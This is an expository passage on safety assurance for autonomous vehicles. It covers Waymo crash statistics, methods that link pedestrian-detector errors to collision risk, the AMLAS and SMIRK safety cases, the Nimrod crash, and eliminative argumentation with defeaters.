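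The human baseline is also in doubt. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the criticism that the average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Insurance data are evidence against this explanation. Waymo cites a study of 25 million miles, led by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo's collaboration, in which Waymo's cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Infobae also quotes the safety researcher Phil Koopman, who warns that aggregate figures can serve as public relations and play down unusual failures. His warning is reasonable because a fleet with an excellent average can still have a failure region that a search would expose.

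The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body of American car insurers, independently found a similar advantage when it studied about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* adds that injury crashes were 81% less frequent, but that in Austin the overall crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers'.

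At the national rate of 2013, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the distance Waymo's fleet has driven. A fleet as safe as those drivers would have a 5% chance of no deaths and a 21% chance of one or none, so a single death would not show whether Waymo's fleet is safer. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes, and it doesn't report them separately.

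### What a software update does to the record

The 271.3 million miles cover every Waymo software and hardware release. Waymo explains that it pools them because dividing the miles among releases would leave too few for each. The pooled figure is a good measure of how the service has affected road safety so far. Waymo relies on its internal safety framework and safety case for the separate question of whether next month's software is safe.

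Treating each update as a new car with no history seems absurd, as Strigini remarks, but so does giving it full credit for the old version's record. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much driving a new version needs between these extremes. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough for 95% confidence that it matches human drivers, given 90% prior confidence in the stricter goal. If the manufacturer is certain that the new version is no worse, the old miles count in full and no further driving is necessary. If it is 99% sure, the new version needs 19 million miles of its own without a death. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than twice what the old version needed from the start.

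In that last result, the engineers seem worse off for having the old record because conservative inference assumes the worst about the remaining 20%. In the worst case, the old version was nearly perfect and the update introduced a dangerous fault. Any number of safe miles with the old version is consistent with this case, so only miles with the new version can rule it out. The 90% confidence in the stricter goal also applied to the old version, and it carries over to the new one only as far as the engineers can show that the new one is no worse. The same calculation applies when an unchanged car moves to a new city.

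Clubic reports that Waymo added about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, the fleet would cover 19 million miles in five weeks and 170 million in ten months, if every car ran the same release. More frequent kinds of harm take much less time to test. Human drivers in Waymo's areas injure a pedestrian about once every 2.9 million miles. By the rule of three (3/p), a new release that drives 8.7 million miles without such a crash has a lower rate than human drivers, with 95% confidence. The fleet covers that distance in just over two weeks, and a release as good as Waymo's past average has an 80% chance of driving it without injuring a pedestrian. But the fleet drives those miles on public streets, after somebody has already decided on other evidence that the release is fit to drive there.

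## From model test results to system hazards

Before engineers put new self-driving software on public streets, they mostly have test results for the pedestrian detector alone, such as the share of people it finds in labelled images. To draw conclusions about collisions from those results, they need to know how the rest of the car responds when the detector makes a mistake.

Suppose the detector misses a person in 5% of images, and the camera takes ten images a second. The car is travelling at 50 km/h and is 33 m from a person standing in the road. It needs 19.5 m to stop with the required margin and travels 1.4 m between images, so it stops in time if the detector finds the person in at least one of the first ten images. If the misses are independent, the probability of ten in a row is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. If they are fully correlated, so that the detector finds this person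 either in every image or in none, the probability is 5%. The same miss rate can therefore produce risks that differ by a factor of about 500 billion.

Real detectors fall between these extremes. If r is the probability that another miss follows a miss, the probability of ten misses in a row is 0.05 × r⁹. This is about 1 in 10,000 with r = 0.5 and about 1 in 50 with r = 0.9.

### The same error can be harmless or fatal

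How many misses in a row the car can tolerate depends on where the person is and how well the tyres grip:

| Person comes into view at | Dry road | Wet road |
|---|---|---|
| 21 m | 1 | car cannot stop in time |
| 25 m | 3 | car cannot stop in time |
| 33 m | 9 | 4 |
| 50 m | 21 | 16 |

At 33 m on a wet road, five misses in a row are enough for a violation. If misses are independent, the probability of failure rises from one in ten trillion to about 3 in 10 million, even when rain does not affect the detector.

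The tracker can affect the chance of failure as much as road conditions do. Many trackers ignore a single detection because it could be a false alarm. If this one needs three detections to report a person, the car fails whenever the detector finds the person in fewer than three of the ten images. On a dry road with independent misses, the same detector causes this failure about 16,000 times as often as it misses the person in all ten images.

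Other errors do no harm. Sharifi (2024), in *Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*, gives the example of a car that mistakes an animal for a pedestrian and stops. A test of the detector would count this as an error, but the car did the right thing. A false alarm when the road ahead is clear can be dangerous, because a car behind may not expect the braking. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, point out that an emergency braking system can cause severe harm if it brakes when it should not.

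A good average can also hide the errors that matter most. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) describes an unmanned aircraft that must stay within 2 m of the runway's centreline while it taxis. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from camera images, and a conventional controller steers. The developers trained one version of the network only in clear weather. In a simulated test under an overcast sky, it raised practically no false alarms but recognised only 1% of the cases in which the aircraft was more than 2 m off. If the aircraft were that far off in 1% of images, the network would still classify about 99% of all images correctly.

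### Working backwards from the hazard

Engineers can start from a collision and work out which errors the detector must not make. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues developed a method for this in *The missing link* (2021) because they found that earlier safety cases skipped this step. One published template for automated vehicles includes a sample claim of at most 89 crashes per million miles and another that a detector recognises traffic lights in 87% of images, but it contains no argument about how the detection rate affects the crash rate.

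The method takes a hazard analysis as its input. For each hazard, engineers describe a scenario in which a wrong action by the car leads to a crash, and then every sequence of perception errors that would cause that action. Salay and colleagues call the pair a hazardous misperception pattern. In one of their examples, a car is waiting to turn left, and the errors are those that make it believe no vehicle is coming. For the pedestrian car, the scenario could be a person standing in the road who comes into view at 33 m, and the errors would be ten misses in a row. In simplified form, the argument limits the probability of a crash caused by perception errors by adding up, over all patterns,

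P(scenario) × P(errors, given the scenario) × P(crash, given both).

Suppose the manufacturer tolerates one violation from this pattern in 100 million crossings, the scenario occurs in one crossing in 100, and ten misses in a row always lead to a violation. The detector may then miss a person ten times in a row in at most one in a million of these encounters. Engineers next divide this allowance among conditions that affect only perception, such as lighting. If 1% of the encounters involve a dark coat at dusk and engineers assign them half of the allowance, the detector may miss ten times in a row in at most one in 20,000 of those dusk encounters.

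Finally, Salay and colleagues divide the allowance into error rates for single images, which ordinary detector tests can measure. In the pedestrian example, the permitted rate depends heavily on how correlated the misses are. A detector can miss 37% of dark coats at dusk and still meet the limit if its misses are independent, but only 0.005% if they are fully correlated. Engineers can avoid assuming either by testing on video and counting runs of ten misses directly, but by the rule of three they would need about 60,000 dusk encounters without such a run to show that the detector meets the limit.

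The method gives each component requirement a reason that an outsider can check, and the analysis of the car's dynamics remains valid when the developers replace the detector. The method assumes that all other parts of the car work as designed and that the list of error patterns is complete. A tester can try to refute the second assumption by feeding the car errors that are not on the list and looking for a crash. For example, a list with only missed people and wrong positions would have left out the changing labels in the Uber crash.

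### Searching the car and the detector separately

In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017), the system under test is a car that brakes automatically and must stay more than 5 m from any obstacle. Its camera images contain far too many colour values to search together with speeds and pedal positions. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia therefore search the vehicle and the network separately and pass results from one search to the other:

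1. Replace the network with an imaginary one that is always right, and find the driving situations in which the car meets its requirement.
2. Replace it with one that is always wrong, and find the situations in which the car violates the requirement.
3. Keep the situations that appear in both results. Here the outcome depends on the network, so this is the region of uncertainty.
4. Search the images that belong to this region for ones that the real network gets wrong. This step runs only the network and varies a few features of the scene instead of single pixels.
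5. Simulate the whole car with those errors. If it violates the requirement, report a counterexample. If not, update the region and return to step 4.

If a pedestrian crosses the road at 1.4 m/s without stopping, missed detections matter only in a small region, where the pedestrian steps out between 19.5 m and 28 m ahead of the car. At less than 19.5 m, the car cannot stop even with a perfect detector. If the car's path, including the margins, is 2.8 m wide, the pedestrian clears it in two seconds, during which the car travels 28 m. A pedestrian who steps out farther ahead than that is safe even if they are never detected. The engineer can ignore misses outside this region for this scenario.

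Dreossi and colleagues demonstrated the method on two versions of the braking system, with image networks that included AlexNet and Inception-v3.

The region is reliable only if the two imaginary networks represent the best and worst cases. They may not, because a network that is sometimes right can be worse than one that is always wrong. Suppose a runner is about to cross just behind the car. If the detector never detects the runner, the car drives past in time. If it detects them throughout, the car stops. If it detects them for only half a second, the car may slow down just enough to hit them. Apollo's planner showed this kind of indecision on the Californian test track. Engineers can test the assumption about best and worst cases by simulating random mixtures of detections and misses outside the region, where both imaginary networks were safe. A single violation there would refute the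 assumption.

### Injecting errors into a driving system

Error injection leaves out the detector. Testers insert errors into the list of objects that perception passes to the controller and observe how the car drives. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) reports 18,356 simulated runs, 9,661 of them with injected errors. An automated car had to cross a street at a junction without traffic lights while five other vehicles with right of way drove through at up to 54 km/h. The controller predicted when the junction would be free and adjusted the car's speed to arrive in a gap.

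The table gives the odds of a collision for each type of error, as a multiple of the odds without injected errors. Only about 1% of runs without injected errors ended in a collision, so a ratio of 5 means roughly five times as many collisions.

| Injected error | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| A real vehicle is missing | 5.20 |
| Part of the view is blocked | 4.92 |
| All positions are rotated | 2.52 |
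| A vehicle appears that does not exist | 2.23 |
| Information arrives late | 1.81 |
| All distances are wrong by the same proportion | 1.46 (not statistically significant) |

Across all errors, the odds of a collision were 3.09 times as high as normal. The details of an error mattered even more than its type. When testers hid the first vehicle, or invented a vehicle in its place, the odds were 6.09 times as high as normal. The same errors about the third vehicle reduced the odds to 0.24 times the normal level, perhaps because they led the car to choose a different gap. Rotating all positions by 25° to the right multiplied the odds by 7.23, but no rotation to the left had a significant effect. A delay of 0.29 seconds made no significant difference, while one of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. A detector's accuracy score would not distinguish between errors about the first and third vehicles,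 or between rotations to the left and right.

The experiment also included both extremes of the worked example. The program switched intermittent errors on or off separately in each 14.5-millisecond cycle, and set permanent errors on or off once, at the start of the run. At a given error rate, both affect the same share of cycles on average. Permanent errors multiplied the odds of a collision by 3.86 and intermittent ones by 2.34, so correlated errors were worse, but by far less than a factor of 500 billion. The simplified controller probably reacts to each new list of objects, so a brief error can already change its plan. The pedestrian car tolerates scattered misses only because one detection is enough to start it braking and keep it braking. Engineers have to verify that their tracker and controller work this way.

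Some of the study's other results are hard to believe. Nascimento and colleagues report that the smallest distance between the car and other vehicles averaged 8.62 m in normal runs, without injected errors, and 1.73 m less in the runs with permanent errors. But the probability of applying the error in those runs ranged from 1% to 50%, so only about 18% of them contained an error. If the rest had been like normal runs, the average distance in the affected runs would have had to fall by 9.5 m, which is more than the original 8.62 m. Something else, possibly timing, must have differed whenever the injection program was switched on. This weakens every comparison with the normal runs. Comparisons within the injected runs are more reliable, and there the odds of a collision were about 13 times as high at an error probability of 50% as at 1%.

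Nascimento and colleagues tested a single junction with a simple controller and caution that the effect sizes apply only to that set-up. To use the method for the pedestrian car, an engineer has to assume that the injected errors resemble those of the real detector in frequency, duration and circumstances. The engineer can try to refute this assumption using recorded drives with labelled pedestrians. The engineer replays the detector's actual errors in the simulator, then injects artificial errors at the same average rate. If the real errors cause far more collisions, the artificial ones were too mild.

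### Mapping the boundary of hazardous behaviour

The table of tolerable misses is a simple hazard boundary. It separates the combinations of distance, road surface and missed images that lead to a violation from those that don't. The boundary is easy to calculate for one person standing in the road, but for a full driving system with traffic, weather and many kinds of error, it has to come from simulation.

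*Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (2023) presents MLCSHE (ML Component Safety Hazard Envelope), a method that searches for this boundary. Sharifi develops the method further. MLCSHE takes as input a simulator, a description of the possible scenarios, and the range of outputs the component could produce. It keeps one population of scenarios and another of component behaviours, improves each separately, and combines members of both for every simulation. The score favours combinations close to the boundary over those that cause the most violent crashes.

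Sharifi treats the boundary as probabilistic for two reasons. In the CARLA driving simulator, testers cannot fully control how pedestrians move, so the same combination may end safely in one run and badly in the next. Trained components can also respond very differently to similar inputs, so a mostly safe region may contain unsafe points.

In a case study on an automated vehicle, MLCSHE found significantly more distinct boundary cases than a standard genetic algorithm or random search, with less simulation. This shows that splitting the problem helps the search. It is weaker evidence that the resulting map is complete, because the total number of boundary cases is unknown.

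Developers can use such a map to choose which errors to train away and to design a monitor that blocks the component's dangerous outputs during the drive. However, the search may choose any output within the permitted range, including sequences that the real detector would never produce, and the map doesn't show how often a dangerous combination occurs. An engineer can try to refute the map by simulating random combinations from the side marked as safe. If 300 are simulated and all pass, the share of violations there is below 1% with 95% confidence. This is enough for planning tests but much too weak to support a claim about one crossing in a million.

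### Weighting errors by how often they occur

Reliability models supply the missing frequencies. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) describes one that combines local robustness with the operational distribution. The model divides the possible inputs into small cells. For each cell i, engineers estimate the probability pᵢ that an input in real use falls into it, and the share λᵢ of inputs in the cell that the component gets wrong. The probability of an error on a random input is then

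P(error) = Σ pᵢ λᵢ.

The result is still a probability per image, and turning it into a probability per crossing again requires an assumption about how errors cluster.

*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) uses cells that a person can understand, such as "fog at dawn or dusk", and calls them situations. Engineers count successes and failures in each situation, for example while the component runs in shadow mode, processing real sensor data without controlling the car. If the system assigns a probability of only 80% to a situation when a failure occurs, it adds 0.8 of a failure to that situation and the remaining 0.2 to the alternatives. The method produces an estimate for each situation and an average weighted by how often the situations occur, both with a measure of the uncertainty caused by limited data.

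Herd and colleagues applied CUBICS to a YOLOv12 object detector and a public collection of road images. The table shows the detector's recall for people, the share of real people it found. The last column adds the probability of ten misses in a row, assuming misses within a situation are independent.

| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated recall | Ten misses in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 1 in 40,000 |
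| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 1 in 36,000 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 1 in 18 |

Fewer than one in 1,000 of the people in these images appear in fog at dawn or dusk, but they add about 1 in 20,000 to the overall probability of ten misses in a row. This contribution alone is twice the total probability calculated from the pooled recall. A mixture of easy and hard situations therefore produces correlated errors even when misses are independent within each situation.

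The estimate for fog rests on only 22 people. If they are independent observations, the true recall could be between about 8% and 45%, but they may not be independent, because several of them may appear in the same photograph. Herd and colleagues treat fog as needing more testing before anyone can judge it. That seems too cautious, because even 45% is far below the detector's average, which is reason enough for a manufacturer to keep the car off the road in such fog until the detector improves.

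The weighted average of all situations is 0.653, the same as the pooled recall, because the weights come from the same images, but its stated uncertainty is about 21 times as large. The average would change only for a fleet that drives in a different mix of conditions. These recall figures also count distant and half-hidden people the same as close ones, so they do not give the car's miss rate at 33 m.

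CUBICS assumes that the failure rate is constant within each situation and that the list of situations is complete. Herd and colleagues warn that misses may cluster in conditions the list doesn't distinguish, such as dark clothing at night. An engineer can test for this by dividing the night images by clothing and comparing the results. If the detector finds 80% of people in light coats and 30% of those in dark ones, "night" should not be treated as a single situation. Data quickly runs short as the divisions get finer, though, since ten conditions with three values each already give 59,049 situations. Herd and colleagues tested only one component and left combining several for later work.

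For the taxiing aircraft, Asaadi and colleagues also modelled how errors develop over time, using a dynamic Bayesian network, a probability model in which the state at one moment influences the state at the next. The model combines the camera image, the neural network's estimates, an alarm for unusual images and the aircraft's previous position into a probability for each possible true position, up to two seconds ahead. The claim that the aircraft is taxiing safely no longer holds once the probability of being more than 2 m off reaches 30%.

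In the overcast test, where the neural network alone recognised 1% of the violations, this model recognised 99%, but it also wrongly rejected 20% of the safe positions. The comparison may overstate the model's advantage, because Asaadi and colleagues built it from about 37,000 simulated images that may have included overcast weather, which this neural network had never seen in training. New weather and new runways would be a harder test. Across all the moments when the model gives a 95% probability that the aircraft is within the limit, the aircraft should be within it about 95% of the time. A clearly lower share would refute the model.

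### Whether the links are any better than the accuracy score

A sceptic could object that these methods replace one unsupported assumption with several. Instead of assuming that 95% accuracy is good enough, the engineer has to assume that the list of error patterns is complete, that artificial errors resemble real ones, or that all foggy evenings are alike. If one of these assumptions is false, the final number may be as misleading as the accuracy score, and it will look more trustworthy because of how it was derived.

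There is little evidence yet for any of these links, and most of the tests took place in simulation, on one or two systems. But an engineer who relies on the accuracy score alone also makes assumptions, for instance that errors are equally harmful and don't cluster, and never writes them down. Stating an assumption lets others look for a counterexample.

Some of these checks take little effort. If the detector misses 5% of images independently, it should miss a person in both of the first two images in about 2.5 of every 1,000 encounters. If testers count ten such encounters in 1,000, the misses are almost certainly not independent, because independent misses would produce a count that high in less than one in 1,000 tests of this size.

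Finding a correct replacement is much harder. Suppose that 1% of people are hard to see and the detector misses them in 90% of images, while it misses everyone else in about 4%. The overall miss rate is again 5%, and about ten encounters in 1,000 begin with two misses. Estimating r from those pairs gives about 0.2, so the formula 0.05 × r⁹ puts the probability of ten misses in a row at roughly 2 in 100 million. The true probability is 1 in 290, about 160,000 times as high, because after several misses the person is almost certainly one of those who are hard to see. A model that fits short runs of misses perfectly can therefore still greatly underestimate the probability of the long runs that kill people.

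Engineers can also test a whole chain of links at once by predicting something that happens often enough to count. They might use the detector's recorded errors to predict that the car starts braking half a second late in one encounter out of 1,000. They then compare this prediction with 10,000 encounters on a test track or in the fleet's logs. If they find 80 late reactions instead of the expected ten, at least one link is wrong, even though the car may not have hit anyone. If they find about ten, the chain has passed the test, but only for half-second delays and the kinds of encounter that occurred.

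A missing scenario or error type is the hardest gap to find this way. Rueß and Burton use the term "semantic gap" for a difference between what a system should do and what its specification describes, and attribute such gaps partly to environments that nobody can specify completely. If neither the hazard analysis nor the simulator includes people on electric scooters, the calculated risk will leave them out even if every link from the detector to the car is correct.

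## Building a safety case that records its own doubts

A manufacturer that wants to sell the pedestrian car has to combine its detector tests, simulator searches and track tests in one safety case. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) reports that the safety case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. In that much text, a reviewer can easily overlook a claim without evidence or a missing hazard, such as the electric scooters.

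### Drawing the argument

Goal structuring notation turns the argument into a tree diagram. Each rectangle contains a goal, which is a claim that is either true or false. A parallelogram contains a strategy, which explains how smaller goals support a larger one, and a circle contains a solution, which is a piece of evidence. Context and assumptions appear beside the goals they apply to. Black-headed arrows lead from each claim to its support, and white-headed arrows lead to its context. A hollow diamond under a goal means that its support is still missing.

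The table sets out a small argument for one scenario from the previous section, in which the car is travelling at 50 km/h when a person standing in the road comes into view 33 m away.

| Label | Element | Content | Attached to |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Goal | The car violates the 0.5 m requirement in this scenario in at most one crossing in 100 million | – |
| C1 | Context | City streets, up to 50 km/h, dry roads, daylight and dusk | G1 |
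| A1 | Assumption | The scenario arises in at most one crossing in 100 | G1 |
| S1 | Strategy | Argue separately about the detector and the rest of the car | G1 |
| G2 | Goal | The car stops in time if the detector finds the person in at least one of the first ten images | S1 |
| G3 | Goal | The detector misses the person in all ten images in at most one of a million such encounters | S1 |
| Sn1 | Solution | Braking tests on a track | G2 |
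| Sn2 | Solution | Three million recorded encounters without ten misses in a row | G3 |
| Sn3 | Solution | A simulator search that found no run of ten misses | G3 |

A reviewer can check each step. Multiplying one in 100 by one in a million gives one in 100 million, so G1 follows from G2, G3 and A1. Three million encounters without a failure support G3 with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. The reviewer can also see that nothing supports A1 and ask for a traffic count.

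### AMLAS and the SMIRK case

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), the University of York's method for machine-learning components, covers the part of the argument under G3. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides template arguments and a process for producing the evidence for them. The process has six stages and produces 34 items, such as requirements, datasets and test results. According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), AMLAS is meant for components that learn from labelled data before they go into service, and its safety requirements always concern performance and robustness.

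*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete AMLAS safety case for SMIRK, an open-source system that brakes for pedestrians in a simulator. When SMIRK's radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network uses the camera image to classify the object as a pedestrian or not. A second network, an anomaly detector, rejects images unlike the training data, so that the car does not brake for a traffic cone. Borg and colleagues chose the simplest operational design domain they could. It consists of country roads in clear daylight, with a speed limit of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed.

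In Stage 1, which sets the scope, the team required SMIRK to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. They identified two hazards, missing a pedestrian and braking for something that is not a pedestrian, which they called ghost braking. They judged that a driver could usually make up for a missed pedestrian by braking but could do nothing about ghost braking. The first judgement depends on the driver being attentive, and people who trust an automatic brake may pay less attention.

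In stage 2, the team turned these hazards into requirements for the network. It must be 93% accurate for pedestrians within 80 m and miss at most 7% of those within 50 m. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, it must miss a pedestrian no more than once. Formal inspections added two more requirements, that the network must recognise pedestrians of any size and of any appearance. The numbers are the weak point. The 93% comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance, and Borg and colleagues tested that it suited SMIRK but did not derive it from a tolerable rate of collisions. The rule about sequences limits clusters of misses, but a network that never detects one pedestrian in 100 could still meet all three figures.

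Stage 3 covers the data. The team generated 4,928 simulated scenarios with eight human figures, varying their speed, direction and distance, and another 100 with simple shapes such as cones and spheres. They trained the network on three adult figures and kept three others, including a child, for the final tests, so the network cannot do well on those tests by memorising figures. But eight figures are very few, all the children in the simulator's catalogue are boys, and a few shapes have to represent everything that is not a person. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that using simulated data particularly limits the validity of these negative examples.

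In stage 4, they trained a standard network with about 7.5 million weights and chose how confident it must be before it reports a pedestrian. They set this threshold to keep false alarms to about one in 1,000 images. A higher threshold would have reduced one hazard, ghost braking, but increased the other, missed pedestrians.

For stage 5, engineers from a company that had not helped develop the network tested it on the reserved figures. They planned separate results for near and distant pedestrians, runners, children and people partly outside the picture. The network's answer counts as correct only if the overlap between its box and the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover, so a box drawn too large around a real pedestrian is an error, even though braking would be right.

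Stage 6 tests the whole system. Six properties of a pedestrian scenario, such as the person's speed and direction, allow 2,430 combinations. The team selected 25 that together include every pair of values, and also ran each with random changes of up to 10%. Covering every pair can still miss important combinations. The 25 include a child who runs diagonally towards the car, a child who walks straight across the road and adults who run straight across, but no child who runs straight across. The image tests included such children, but the team recorded all those images from a stationary car. Borg and colleagues consider systematic tests a necessary starting point, and they left a search for failures to future work.

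The anomaly detector also creates a danger. Once it has rejected an object, SMIRK ignores that object in all later images, so one wrong rejection can stop the car from braking for a real person. The pedestrian car, by contrast, needs only one correct detection to start braking. The team also had to switch SMIRK's anomaly detector off for objects within 10 m, where its results were highly unreliable.

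Borg and colleagues make a modest claim, since they stress that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle, and they published enough detail for outsiders to find these gaps. However, AMLAS has the developers argue at every stage that they have met the requirements, and it relies on the same people to notice when they have not.

### Confirmation bias and the loss of a Nimrod

Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, argued in 2011 that engineers should be asked to show that a system is unsafe rather than safe, as they already do in hazard analysis. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice supporting evidence and explain away the rest, a tendency called confirmation bias. Leveson also found hardly any empirical evidence that safety cases make systems safer.

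*CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) gives the crash of a British Nimrod patrol aircraft as an example of this bias. On 2 September 2006, the aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the independent review published in 2009, concluded that fuel had probably ignited on a hot-air duct near a fuel tank. The danger came from design changes made decades earlier. The safety case that BAE Systems completed for the Nimrod fleet the year before the crash had failed to identify it.

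Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe, because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and neither the Ministry of Defence nor its independent adviser, QinetiQ, insisted that it resolve them. In Haddon-Cave's view, a careful safety case would have revealed the danger and prevented the crash.

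The Nimrod is therefore evidence that a safety case can be biased, but not clear evidence that safety cases cause bias. Thirty years of flying had convinced people that the aircraft was safe before the safety case was written. The document made it look as though somebody had checked. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the practice but proposed shorter documents, written by the people who operate the aircraft, and a new name, "risk cases". The new name would at least remind authors to look for risks.

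### Arguing by removing doubts

Eliminative argumentation builds Leveson's advice into the argument. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed it at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Engineers write down the reasons why a claim might be false and then try to eliminate each one with evidence. These reasons are defeaters. Khakzad Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*, describe three types, each of which could apply to the pedestrian car:

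- A rebutting defeater gives a reason why a claim may be false. Against G3, an engineer could write, "Unless the detector keeps missing people in dark coats at dusk."
- An undermining defeater gives a reason why evidence may be unreliable. Against Sn2, the recorded encounters, it could be, "But the people who labelled the video overlooked the dark coats too." The test would then not count those misses.
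- An undercutting defeater gives a reason why the conclusion may not follow, even if the evidence is correct. Against the step from Sn3 to G3, it could be, "Unless the search had little chance of finding a run of ten misses."

Not every method uses three types of defeater. The challenge extension to goal structuring notation and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) use only two, rebutting and undercutting.

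The evidence against a defeater can itself have defeaters. To answer the doubt about labels, the manufacturer might hire a second team to label the same video. But both teams would see the same dark pictures, so an infrared recording would be a better check. The process stops when the engineers mark a defeater as "assumed OK" because they think the answer is obvious. A sceptical reviewer can start with these marks, since they show where the engineers stopped looking for further doubts.

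In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby combine a systematic search for defeaters with stricter reasoning. A case should explain in ordinary language why the system has the properties claimed for it, and each conclusion should follow necessarily from its premises. G3 does not follow necessarily from the recorded encounters alone, so the engineers must add a side claim that the recordings resemble the traffic the car will meet. A critic can then attack that claim directly. The method also lets critics build a counter-case, which argues for the opposite conclusion. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) presents this as a way to reduce confirmation bias.

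The most important rule, given in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), is that a case is incomplete, and its top claim unsupported, until the team has either refuted each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. Under this rule, BAE Systems could not have presented the Nimrod case as finished with 40% of its hazards open.

But the rule applies only to defeaters that somebody has thought of. A case with no open defeaters is like a simulator search that found no failures, and its value depends on how hard people looked. Researchers could test whether writing defeaters helps people find flaws by planting some in a safety case and giving it to two groups of reviewers, only one of which has to write defeaters. If that group finds no more of the flaws than the other, the method adds paperwork without reducing bias.

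### One counterexample and its consequences

Suppose a new search with a better algorithm finds a simulated crossing at dusk in which the detector misses a person in a dark coat in all ten images. Sn3, the earlier search that found nothing, then no longer supports G3. But the counterexample doesn't refute G3 by itself, because G3 allows ten misses in a row in one encounter out of a million.

The engineers record the dark coat as a rebutting defeater of G3 and try to refute it. Perhaps the simulator draws dark coats badly, which seems plausible at first because the three million recorded encounters contain no run of ten misses. To check, they compare the dusk recordings with infrared video and find 30 encounters in which both the detector and the labellers missed someone in a dark coat. The undermining defeater of Sn2 was therefore correct. The rebutting defeater of G3 is also correct, because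 30 in three million is one in 100,000, ten times the limit in G3. By the same arithmetic as before, the car violates its requirement in one in 10 million crossings in this scenario, which defeats G1 as well. G2 and its braking tests are unaffected because they concern what the car does after a detection.

The engineers could repair the detector by adding examples of dark coats to its training data. This would invalidate all the evidence for G3, because retraining changes the whole network. They could easily replay the old recordings through the new network, but they could not use the 30 failures to test it after training it on them. If dark coats at dusk may account for half of the permitted failures, as in the previous section, the engineers would need about 60,000 new encounters of this kind without a run of ten misses. They would also have to repeat the simulator search from the beginning.

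They could instead narrow the operational design domain, for example by limiting the car to 30 km/h at dusk. At that speed it needs about 9 m to stop with the required margin. The detector then has 29 images instead of ten in which to find the person, and the last one shows the person from 10 m away rather than 20 m. The daytime results remain valid because the network has not changed. The engineers still need dusk recordings at the lower speed and a test of whatever the car uses to detect dusk. A clock and a light sensor would be enough, and conventional methods can verify both. But the change raises a new defeater, "Unless the same thing happens in an underpass at noon."

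The last option is to accept the defeater as a residual doubt. This would be reasonable for the person in the mirrored costume, whom the detector misses in one crossing out of 10 billion, or 1% of what G1 allows. It isn't reasonable for the dark coat, which causes ten times as many failures as G1 allows for the whole scenario. Someone also has to take responsibility for accepting the doubt and decide what would require reconsidering it, such as a costume parade on the car's route.

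Defeaters can also appear after the car goes on sale. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recommends a procedure for investigating them quickly and dealing with the most significant first. In the dark coat example, the manufacturer could immediately limit the car's speed at dusk and retrain the detector later.

### A number for the whole argument

Some researchers want to express confidence in an entire safety case as a number. The obvious method is to give each claim a probability and combine them, but the result depends on how engineers' doubts about the claims are related, which they rarely know. Suppose the top claim depends on 100 others and engineers are 99% sure of each. If their doubts are independent, the probability that all 100 claims are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If one shared mistake would make all of them false together, the probability is 99%. If only one of them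 can be false at a time, the doubts add up to 100% and the probability is zero. The same judgements are therefore compatible with any result from 0 to 99%.

A weighted average avoids such low figures but can conceal a fatal flaw. If nine claims have 99% confidence and a tenth is refuted, the average is still 89%, even though the car is unsafe if any one claim is false. Goodenough and colleagues instead count eliminated defeaters, so a claim with eight of its ten known defeaters eliminated gets "8 out of 10". An author can raise this to "98 out of 100" by adding and refuting 90 trivial defeaters.

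In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined the proposed methods for calculating confidence. They found that inventors usually supported a method with one worked example that gave a plausible answer, and seldom with experiments or historical data. Graydon and Holloway showed that the methods can give implausible answers in other cases, and concluded that nobody should recommend them as a basis for approving a critical system without further validation. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) cites their study for the related warning that people can manipulate confidence figures to create an illusion of rigour.

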